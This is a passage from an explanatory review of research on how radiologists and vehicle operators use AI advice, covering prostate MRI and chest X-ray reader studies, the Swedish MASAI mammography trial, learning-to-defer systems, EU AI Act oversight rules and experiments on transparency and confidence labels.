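Several comments suggest that the comparisons did not fit the way sonographers work. One clinician found that the marked boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image", and that some lay in areas too blurred to judge by eye. Another wanted no explanation, only proof that the algorithm was accurate. None of the ten clinicians had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Nicolson and colleagues suggest training clinicians to use such explanations, or linking the explanations to diagnostic guidelines clinicians already follow.

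## Radiologists who underuse good advice

The clinicians in the fetal ultrasound experiment would have done better to copy the network, but they were working without their usual method. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortfall among specialists doing familiar work. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate to decide whether each patient had clinically significant cancer. Tissue samples had already established the correct diagnoses. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction and outlined any suspected tumour, but gave no confidence score.

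In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed 75 scans. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The second round took place at least 30 days later and had 100 scans, 50 of them from the first round. Before it began, each radiologist saw a page comparing their own first-round accuracy with the AI's and with their accuracy after seeing its predictions. The page also showed how often they had changed an answer, and whether the change was for the better. In the second round, the AI's prediction appeared with the scan from the start.

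| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round, 75 scans** | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| **Second round, 100 scans** | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| **The 50 shared scans, first round** | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| **The 50 shared scans, second round** | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists did no better after the feedback than before it. The human-AI team's overall accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.6% between rounds, but the AI's own accuracy rose too, which suggests that the new scans were easier.

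### Why the team beat the radiologists but not the AI

The eight radiologists made 600 diagnoses in the first round. They were right in 379 on their own and in 397 with the AI's help, while the AI's predictions were right in 416. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI 181 times, and because the question was yes-or-no, one side had to be right each time.

| | Radiologist switched to the AI's answer | Radiologist kept own answer |
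|---|---|---|
| **AI was right (109)** | 29 | 80 |
| **Radiologist was right (72)** | 8 | 64 |

The team beat the radiologists because switching to the AI's answer corrected 29 errors and introduced only eight. One radiologist also abandoned three correct answers that the AI had agreed with, so the net gain was 18 correct answers. The team did worse than the AI because the radiologists kept their own answer in 144 disagreements, of which they were right in 64 and the AI was right in 80. Their relative AI reliance was 27%, higher than the dermatologists' 10% but still low.

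The radiologists were fairly good at choosing when to switch to the AI's answer. The AI was right in 78% of the disagreements where they switched and 56% of those where they did not. But they switched in only 20% of disagreements, even though the AI was right in 60%.

Copying the AI every time would have raised the team's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, while picking the right side in every disagreement would have raised it to 81%. To get closer to 81%, a radiologist has to know when to defer to the AI, and an AI that answers only yes or no gives little help. In a survey after the first round, participants suggested that the AI show the probability of cancer.

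The AI was not especially accurate either. It scored 69.3%, the same as answering "no" every time, since 52 of the 75 patients had no significant cancer. But it found more of the cancers than the unaided radiologists (83% against 78%) and correctly cleared more of the patients without significant cancer (63% against 57%). Its lead over the team was statistically significant on the 100 scans of the second round, but not on the 75 scans of the first.

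### What the feedback changed

None of the eight radiologists had beaten the AI's overall accuracy in the first round, with or without its help, and the feedback page showed them this. They then agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 78.4% of final answers, up from 75.5%. When they overruled it, they were right only 35% of the time. Their average trust rating fell from 3 out of 5 after the first round to 2.5 after the second.

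Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the immediate display of the AI's prediction together, so it is unclear which raised agreement. The different mix of scans may also have contributed. Because the feedback covered only averages, radiologists could learn from it that they were overruling the AI too often, but not which predictions to accept. Showing the prediction immediately reduced the median time per scan to 116 seconds, from 145 seconds when radiologists had to diagnose alone first.

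A majority vote of the eight radiologists, each with the AI's help, was right on 55 of the 75 scans in the first round, three more than the AI alone. In the second round, it was right on 75 of 100, one fewer than the AI.

### Chest X-rays with the AI's probabilities

A much larger experiment gave radiologists the probabilities the prostate readers had asked for. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For some X-rays, they saw the AI's estimated probability for each of several conditions. For some, they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

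The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most such findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists for their probabilities and counted a finding as present when the average exceeded 50%. By that standard, the AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the participants. When the standard was instead the average judgment of the other participants, the AI beat only 43 to 48% of them.

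The radiologists did use the AI's probabilities. The average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, because gains on some X-rays cancelled losses on others. The AI helped when it gave a probability close to zero, and did harm when its probability was in the middle range. A middling probability should put a reader on guard, but here it made decisions worse. (The experiment did not test the AI's answers without probabilities, so it cannot show whether those would have done more harm.)

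Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 15 findings and found that yes-or-no accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Both figures are high partly because most patients do not have most of the findings. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.

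### Giving the AI too little weight

Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who combines it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own judgment.

The correct method is easiest to follow in odds. A radiologist starts with her own odds that a patient has a disease. She multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's score is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The ratio must come from patients who look the same to her. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers add two weights, b and d:

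log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has both weights equal to 1. When b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which the researchers call automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives a score with a likelihood ratio of 16. Her odds should rise to 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. If b is one quarter and d is 1, she instead multiplies her odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Her odds rise only to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

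A radiologist who gives good AI advice too little weight benefits less than she could, but does no worse than she would without it. She adjusts her judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so any advice that changes her decision would also have changed it if she had given it full weight. This underweighting, called automation neglect, therefore cannot by itself explain why the AI made some decisions worse.

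### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist may have already taken into account much of what the AI detects. Agarwal and colleagues use the term signal dependence neglect for radiologists' error of treating the AI's score as independent of their own evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the same error, which they call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*.

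In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A radiologist can see a shadow on the X-rays of 100 patients, half of whom have the disease. The AI gives some patients a middling score.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 100 | 900 |
| **All patients with a middling score** | 12 (12%) | 27 (3%) |
| **Patients with a shadow** | 50 | 50 |
| **Patients with a shadow and a middling score** | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |

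When the radiologist sees a shadow, she puts the chance of disease at 50%. A middling score should lower her estimate to 33%, because only 10 of the 30 patients with both a shadow and a middling score are ill. The AI usually gives ill patients with a shadow a high score, so a middling score is evidence against disease.

Across all patients, however, a middling score is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. A radiologist who ignores the overlap multiplies her even odds by 4 and raises her estimate from 50% to 80%, when she should have lowered it.

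If she also gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by about 1.4 and reaches 59%. That is still too high, but it is closer than 80% to the correct figure of 33%. Telling her to trust the AI more would make her estimate worse unless she also learned to allow for the overlap.

The data fit a combination of both errors. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88 in a model where radiologists ignore the overlap. This model matched the radiologists' estimates much better than models where they allow for the overlap. It also reproduced the harm from middling scores, which a model with automation neglect alone could not.

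The model matches the size of the effects less well. In the quarter of readings where the theory predicts that the AI should help, radiologists' estimates moved 9.5 percentage points closer to the right answer on average, while the model implied an improvement of only 1.8 points. The researchers sorted readings partly by what each radiologist had said without the AI, so ordinary variation between two readings of the same X-ray could account for part of the observed effect.

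### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. Their answer depends on the probability the AI gave. When it was close to zero, radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did best. When it was in the middle range, radiologists did better without the AI. They were also no faster with the AI's help. A radiologist with the AI is therefore the best choice in only a few cases.

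The researchers calculated how to divide cases between radiologists and AI when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 and the AI cost nothing, and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would work with the AI far more often.

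This calculation treats each condition separately. In practice, a radiologist may have to read the same X-ray for other conditions, so handing one question to the AI might save little time. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that they were receiving only the cases the AI was unsure about. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, joined the physician Eric Topol in calling for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial, RSNA reported. (Breast screening offers evidence on dividing scans by the AI's score in practice.)

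*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports a related experiment on fact-checking, also recommends automating the cases where the AI is confident, but it recommends showing people the AI's prediction on the rest. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation. People gave the AI too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. The prostate radiologists' feedback page addressed both mistakes by showing their own accuracy beside the AI's, but it did not noticeably improve their decisions.

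Underuse may also fade with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have begun to defer to it. Some still rejected about half of its flags after the hospital system had used it for five years.

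### Lung scans where explanations lowered trust

A clear explanation might reduce underuse. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 20 readers from Dutch hospitals, including three residents. Each reader examined seven computed tomography (CT) scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They counted the nodules, estimated the chance of cancer and recommended a follow-up, then saw the AI's output and could revise all three answers.

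The AI marked nodules, labelled each one benign or malignant, and showed its confidence as a percentage and a small bar graph. Half the readers also saw an explanation that listed the nodule's size, solidity, edge and location.

The confidence scores were hard to interpret, as the readers said. A "malignant" label came with a figure of 25%, 30% or 38%, which the bar graph showed as low, medium or high confidence. So even a high-confidence malignant label was more likely to be wrong than right. A "benign" label shown as low confidence had a figure of 94%.

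Trust fell during the experiment among readers who saw explanations (P=.02) but did not change significantly among the others. The difference between the groups was also significant (P=.03). Some readers had noticed that the AI made different predictions for nodules with similar listed features. They could see that its predictions were inconsistent with its explanations but could not tell why.

Two radiologists had written the explanations, not the AI, and the readers did not know this. The mismatch might have exposed a real inconsistency in the AI, in which case lower trust was appropriate, as Ewals and colleagues suggest. But the AI might instead have responded to something in the scan that the list left out, and readers had no way to tell which had happened.

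Lower trust did not detectably change how much readers relied on the AI. Across both groups, readers changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12, with no significant difference between those who saw explanations and those who did not. With ten readers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The readers' initial follow-up advice was wrong in 46 assessments, and they corrected seven of these after seeing the AI's output. They also changed one correct recommendation to a wrong one. Every patient had cancer, so the experiment could not show whether the AI would lead readers to recommend unnecessary follow-up for healthy people.

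## Breast screening where the AI score decides how a scan is read

A radiologist who sees an AI system's score has to decide how much weight to give it, and Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists do this badly. A clinic can instead use the score earlier, to decide who reads the scan. Breast screening suits this approach because nearly all the women screened are healthy and because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram.

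The main test so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading without AI or to reading with AI support.

### From risk score to reader

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened next:

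1. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
2. The readers saw the risk score in their worklist and on the image monitor.
3. On scans that scored 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious regions and gave each its own score. Radiologists read the scan without these marks first, then switched them on.
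4. The system flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk. Readers had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred a difficult scan to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The risk score ranks scans by how suspicious they are and is not a probability. The developers set it so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, with 10 for the most suspicious. Sorting scans this way requires a good ranking but not a calibrated score. The cut-offs can still drift. In the trial, 7.2% of scans scored 10, rather than the intended tenth.

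The table shows how well the score sorted the scans of the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| **8–9** | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| **10** | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers found. This figure may slightly overstate how well the score identifies cancers, because the readers knew the score and may have searched the low-risk scans less carefully.

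Readers used their own judgement as well as the system's flags. They were told to recall every woman whose scan it flagged as extra high risk, unless the flag was an obvious false alarm, but over the whole trial they recalled only 39% of these women.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the rates in that second paper, published in January 2026.

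| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is within that margin.

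The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant. It came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance could explain part of this gap. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, so those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment did not benefit the women.

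The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

The number of readings fell by 44%, mainly because 92% of scans no longer had a second reader. A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram would save no readings this way. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved, rather than measuring it, using data from the first 80,000 women. At an assumed 50 scans an hour, one radiologist would need 4.6 months less to do the AI group's readings than the other group's.

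### Whether seeing the score helped

Lång and colleagues showed readers the score because they wanted it to bias their decisions. They hoped readers would be less likely to recall healthy women when the score was low, and less likely to dismiss a cancer when it was high. In signal detection terms, readers would shift their criterion, c, according to the score. This is reasonable because cancer is more than 300 times as common among scans that score 10 as among those that score 1 to 7.

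The trial cannot show whether this worked. Besides seeing the scores, the AI group's readers saw marks on suspicious regions, had instructions about the extra-high-risk scans and read most scans alone. The trial had no group whose scans were sorted by a score the readers couldn't see, so the marks alone might account for the extra cancers found.

Lång told AuntMinnie that her team is now running the AI on mammograms from the group screened without it (Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). The researchers can then compare how radiologists did on low-risk and high-risk scans with and without AI. This still won't isolate the score's effect, because the low-risk scans had one reader in one group and two in the other, and the high-risk scans differed in the marks and the recall instruction.

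Sorting by score could also make automation bias worse. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. In MASAI, a low-scoring scan that contained a cancer went to a single reader, who knew that the AI had rated it low-risk. The interval cancer rate, which would include cancers missed in this way, did not rise, so any such harm was probably no larger than the gains elsewhere.

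Experience with AI-supported reading could make radiologists' reading better or worse. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance may grow once radiologists come to see AI-supported reading as safe. In the trial, AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% more overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have learned to use the system and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase.

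Swedish radiologists were divided about such systems in late 2021, when Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed them for *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*. Of the 47 who replied, 25 said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree.

A larger trial is under way in England. Nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

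### Scans that no radiologist reads

If radiologists find only one cancer in about 5,000 low-risk scans, a screening programme might let the AI clear those scans alone. A Spanish trial with 31,301 women tested this by processing every mammogram in two ways. In the standard process, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI process, the AI cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

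*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar proposal from Norway, based on 30,724 past examinations. Under this proposal, radiologists would read about 70% less, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

When an AI reads a scan alone, there is no radiologist to over-rely on its advice or to correct its mistakes. A Dutch team therefore let its model decide only when the model's uncertainty was low, and had two radiologists read the other scans (HealthDay, 2025). The model gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of how uncertain that probability was.

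The separate measure of certainty is useful because a low probability can come from a clearly healthy breast or from an image the model handles poorly. The model ranked scans more accurately when its certainty was high. The Dutch researchers, quoted by AJMC, suggest that the model should decide alone only when the probability is low and the certainty high. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that this strategy cut workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates when applied to more than 40,000 past examinations.

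### Learning when to defer

In MASAI, researchers chose the cut-off between one reader and two. Software can also learn from past cases when to leave a decision to a clinician, which researchers call learning to defer. An early example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It uses the AI's confidence score and does not need the image. For each past case, the developers supply the score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis, and CoDoC learns at which scores the clinicians are more likely than the AI to be right.

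In an invented example, 1,000 past scans fall into three ranges.

| AI's cancer score | Scans | AI right | Clinicians right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 693 | 679 | AI |
| Middle | 250 | 175 | 215 | Clinicians |
| High | 50 | 47 | 44 | AI |

The AI alone is right on 915 scans and the clinicians on 938. Using the better one in each range gives 955. The score need not be calibrated, because the software checks what actually happened in each range. (The example treats all errors as equal, whereas a real system would count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.)

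On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind tested it only in what it calls "hypothetical medical settings", using decisions that clinicians had already made.

CoDoC chooses between the AI and the clinician. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add a third option of giving the clinician the case with the AI's advice. They tested it on Collab-CXR, the chest X-ray data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which include readings with and without AI. The three-way system did better than the two-way system, the AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists who always saw the AI's advice. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the AI's probabilities helped on some X-rays and did harm on others. This result too was calculated from past readings, so we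 don't yet know how radiologists would respond if advice appeared on only some cases.

### A warning zone for mammograms

In a less drastic version, a radiologist still reads every scan, and the software indicates when the AI's prediction is uncertain. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented one such framework at the RSNA meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. Hall (2026) describes its three zones in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* The "rule-in" zone contains scans with a reliable positive prediction, and the "rule-out" zone contains those with a reliable negative prediction. For scans in the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

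| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of cleared scans that were free of cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The summary above Hall's article gives 93% instead of 95%. Radiologists seem to have used the framework, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl calls for "larger reader studies". Hall does not say how many radiologists took part or how many scans they read.

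The scans were unlike those in a screening programme. A third of the scans that unassisted readers cleared showed cancer, but in MASAI's standard group only about 0.2% of the women radiologists cleared developed an interval cancer. A gain from 66% to 95% on the second measure is impossible in ordinary screening because the figure is already above 99%.

The improvement in detection is more interesting, but specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not change significantly. The sample was also small, so it is unclear how much readers got better at telling cancers from harmless findings and how much they became more willing to suspect cancer. The figures also do not show what happened in the uncertain zone, where the warning was supposed to prevent automation bias.

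### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment. This covers most software that interprets scans. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits and help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

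Neither article prescribes a confidence score or an interpretable model. Article 14 has no general rule that a person must check every output, so it does not plainly forbid an AI system from clearing low-risk mammograms alone. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the study by Li and colleagues, warning people that an AI was overconfident mainly made them rely on it too little.

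These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices.

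## Operators of uncrewed vehicles shown reasons and confidence

In several of the medical experiments, clinicians saw a confidence score together with an explanation, or saw low scores mainly on hard images, so it was hard to isolate the score's effect. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2024 experiment on uncrewed vehicles. They varied the reasons and the confidence separately, and randomly chose which correct and which incorrect recommendations to label low-confidence.

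The participants were 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20. On each of 200 missions, a decision aid recommended one of two vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. Each mission assigned weights to travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could improve or worsen a vehicle's figures. After each choice, participants learned whether the aid's recommendation and their own choice were correct.

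The aid was right on 75% of the missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition on the route or miscalculated the effect of one. The map showed all these conditions, so a careful participant could in principle catch every mistake.

### A three-level model of transparency

Transparency here means how much an AI system shows of its aims, reasoning and expectations. Tatasciore and colleagues designed their displays around the Situation-awareness Agent-based Transparency model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what a system can show its operator into three levels:

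1. What the system is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Why it proposes that action: its reasoning and the constraints it considered.
3. What it expects to happen: the likely outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

The levels follow a theory that people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, then understanding what these mean together, and then predicting what comes next. An operator does not always need all three levels. Someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

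Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to increase both hits and correct rejections. They did not expect it to raise trust in every case, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable system should trust it less. They expected the extra information to add to the operator's workload, although a well-designed display could offset some of the increase.

A confidence score would belong to the third level of this model, but Tatasciore and colleagues treated it separately from transparency.

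### The low and high transparency displays

Each participant completed 100 missions with each display. The low transparency display corresponded roughly to the first level of the model. A table showed how heavily the aid weighted travel time, fuel and discovery.

The high transparency display covered all three levels. The table also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each figure, and three bar charts showed how it had calculated this. If the aid had adjusted for a condition such as rain, a symbol appeared above the bar with the amount added or subtracted.

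Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight. An aerial vehicle would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 23, but rain on the aerial vehicle's route adds 6 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the aid fails to account for the rain, it recommends the aerial vehicle. With the low transparency display, the participant has to work out the answer from the map to discover the mistake. With the high transparency display, the participant can spot it by comparing the chart with the map, because the aerial vehicle's bar still shows 20 minutes and has no rain symbol above it.

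In 10% of the missions where the aid was right, its calculation contained an error too small to change the recommendation, so participants who rejected the advice whenever they found a mistake would sometimes have rejected correct advice.

### The effect of showing reasons

The table gives the results for participants with and without confidence labels. The last column is calculated from the first two.

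| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | d-prime | c | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low transparency, no labels** | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 82% |
| **High transparency, no labels** | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 87% |
| **Low transparency, labels** | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83% |
| **High transparency, labels** | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 87% |

In every 100 missions, participants accepted about four more of the 75 good recommendations with the high transparency display than with the low transparency display. They accepted about seven of the 25 bad recommendations with either display. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, rose only because they accepted more of the good recommendations.

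The fall in c shows that operators became more inclined to agree with the advice. However, c fell because they accepted more good advice and no more bad advice, so the change does not indicate growing automation bias. Transparency reduced under-reliance and left over-reliance unchanged.

With high transparency, participants also reached correct decisions about one second faster and rated their workload slightly lower, although they had more to read. Their average trust rating rose from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5, even though the aid was no more accurate.

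These students were better than their aid, unlike the clinicians, who would have done better to copy the AI. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students chose correctly 83% of the time. With low transparency, the human-AI team did no better than that, while with high transparency it beat both the students' practice score and the aid. The students may have improved with practice anyway, as nobody completed the 200 main missions unaided for comparison.

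### Why people still accepted bad advice

One possible reason is that a recommendation makes people less inclined to check the reasoning behind it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students on a similar task. Participants completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Two-thirds of the participants also saw charts of the system's calculations and had to say after each mission whether the charts were accurate.

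They judged the calculations correctly on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to explain why the students in the 2024 experiment accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice.

Other differences between the experiments might matter more. Gegoff and colleagues gave participants up to 60 seconds per mission, and everyone who saw the charts knew that a question about their accuracy would follow. The 2024 participants had 25 seconds and were not asked such a question. Asking operators to look for errors, as well as showing them the reasons, may help, though neither experiment tested this directly. The 93% also includes many missions with no error to find.

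In Gegoff's experiment, recommendations still raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%. This is firmer evidence that the aid helps than the 2024 comparison with practice missions.

### The effect of confidence labels

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants also saw confidence labels. They learned beforehand that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The numbers for each 100 missions show that the labels were accurate.

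| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly confident** | 45 | 5 |
| **Somewhat confident** | 30 | 20 |

Participants paid attention to the labels. The next table averages over the two displays and adds the participants who saw no labels.

| Label | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highly confident** | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |
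| **Somewhat confident** | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| **No label** | 88% | 73% | 11.3 seconds |

When the aid was less confident, people took longer and were more willing to reject its advice, whether it was correct or incorrect. The confidence label itself probably caused this change, because Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels at random within the correct advice and within the incorrect advice. But the extra time did not make people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Their d-prime, which measures this ability, was 1.87 with low confidence and 1.80 with high confidence, and the difference was not statistically significant.

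Across all missions, people with labels did no better than those without on any measure, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out, since each appeared on half the missions. From the table, the "highly confident" label seems to have had more influence. People who saw "somewhat confident" behaved much like people who saw no label, while those who saw "highly confident" accepted more advice of both kinds. This comparison is tentative because it involves different groups of people.

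The labels did not make the reasons more useful either. The charts helped about as much at one confidence level as at the other, although Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt people to study them just when the aid was most likely to be wrong. This result is discouraging for the 2020 military proposal to show reasons and uncertainty together. It is not a full test, though, because Tomsett and colleagues wanted the uncertainty estimate to warn of inputs unlike the training data, and all of these missions were of a familiar kind.

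### When a low score should change a decision

Even the "somewhat confident" advice, marked 60%, was more likely to be right than wrong, which helps to explain why accurate labels brought no gain. With only two options, an operator who knows the label but has no opinion about the vehicles does better to accept this advice than to reject it. Accepting all the advice gives the right choice on 75 of 100 missions. Rejecting the "somewhat confident" advice and accepting the rest gives the right choice on only 65, made up of 45 good recommendations with high confidence and 20 bad ones marked "somewhat confident".

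Labels can help an operator who does have an opinion, just as a calibrated score can help a radiologist decide when to defer. Suppose a participant working alone is right on 83% of missions, as in practice, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. The table shows which would be right when the participant and the aid disagree.

| Label | Aid right, participant wrong | Participant right, aid wrong |
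|---|---|---|
| **Highly confident** | 0.90 × 0.17 = 15% of missions | 0.10 × 0.83 = 8% of missions |
| **Somewhat confident** | 0.60 × 0.17 = 10% of missions | 0.40 × 0.83 = 33% of missions |

The participant should therefore follow the aid when its confidence is high and otherwise keep their own answer. That gives the right choice on 86.5% of missions (the average of 90% and 83%). Without labels, the participant would do best to ignore the aid, because it is right only 75% of the time, and would score 83%.

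Under these assumptions, the labels could have raised accuracy by three or four percentage points, but only if participants formed their own answer first and then adopted the aid's recommendation whenever its confidence was high. They did not quite do this. On high-confidence missions they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every recommendation.

### Pilots with a decision aid for icing

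Confidence information did help in an older experiment with professionals. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw its continually updated confidence.

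The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

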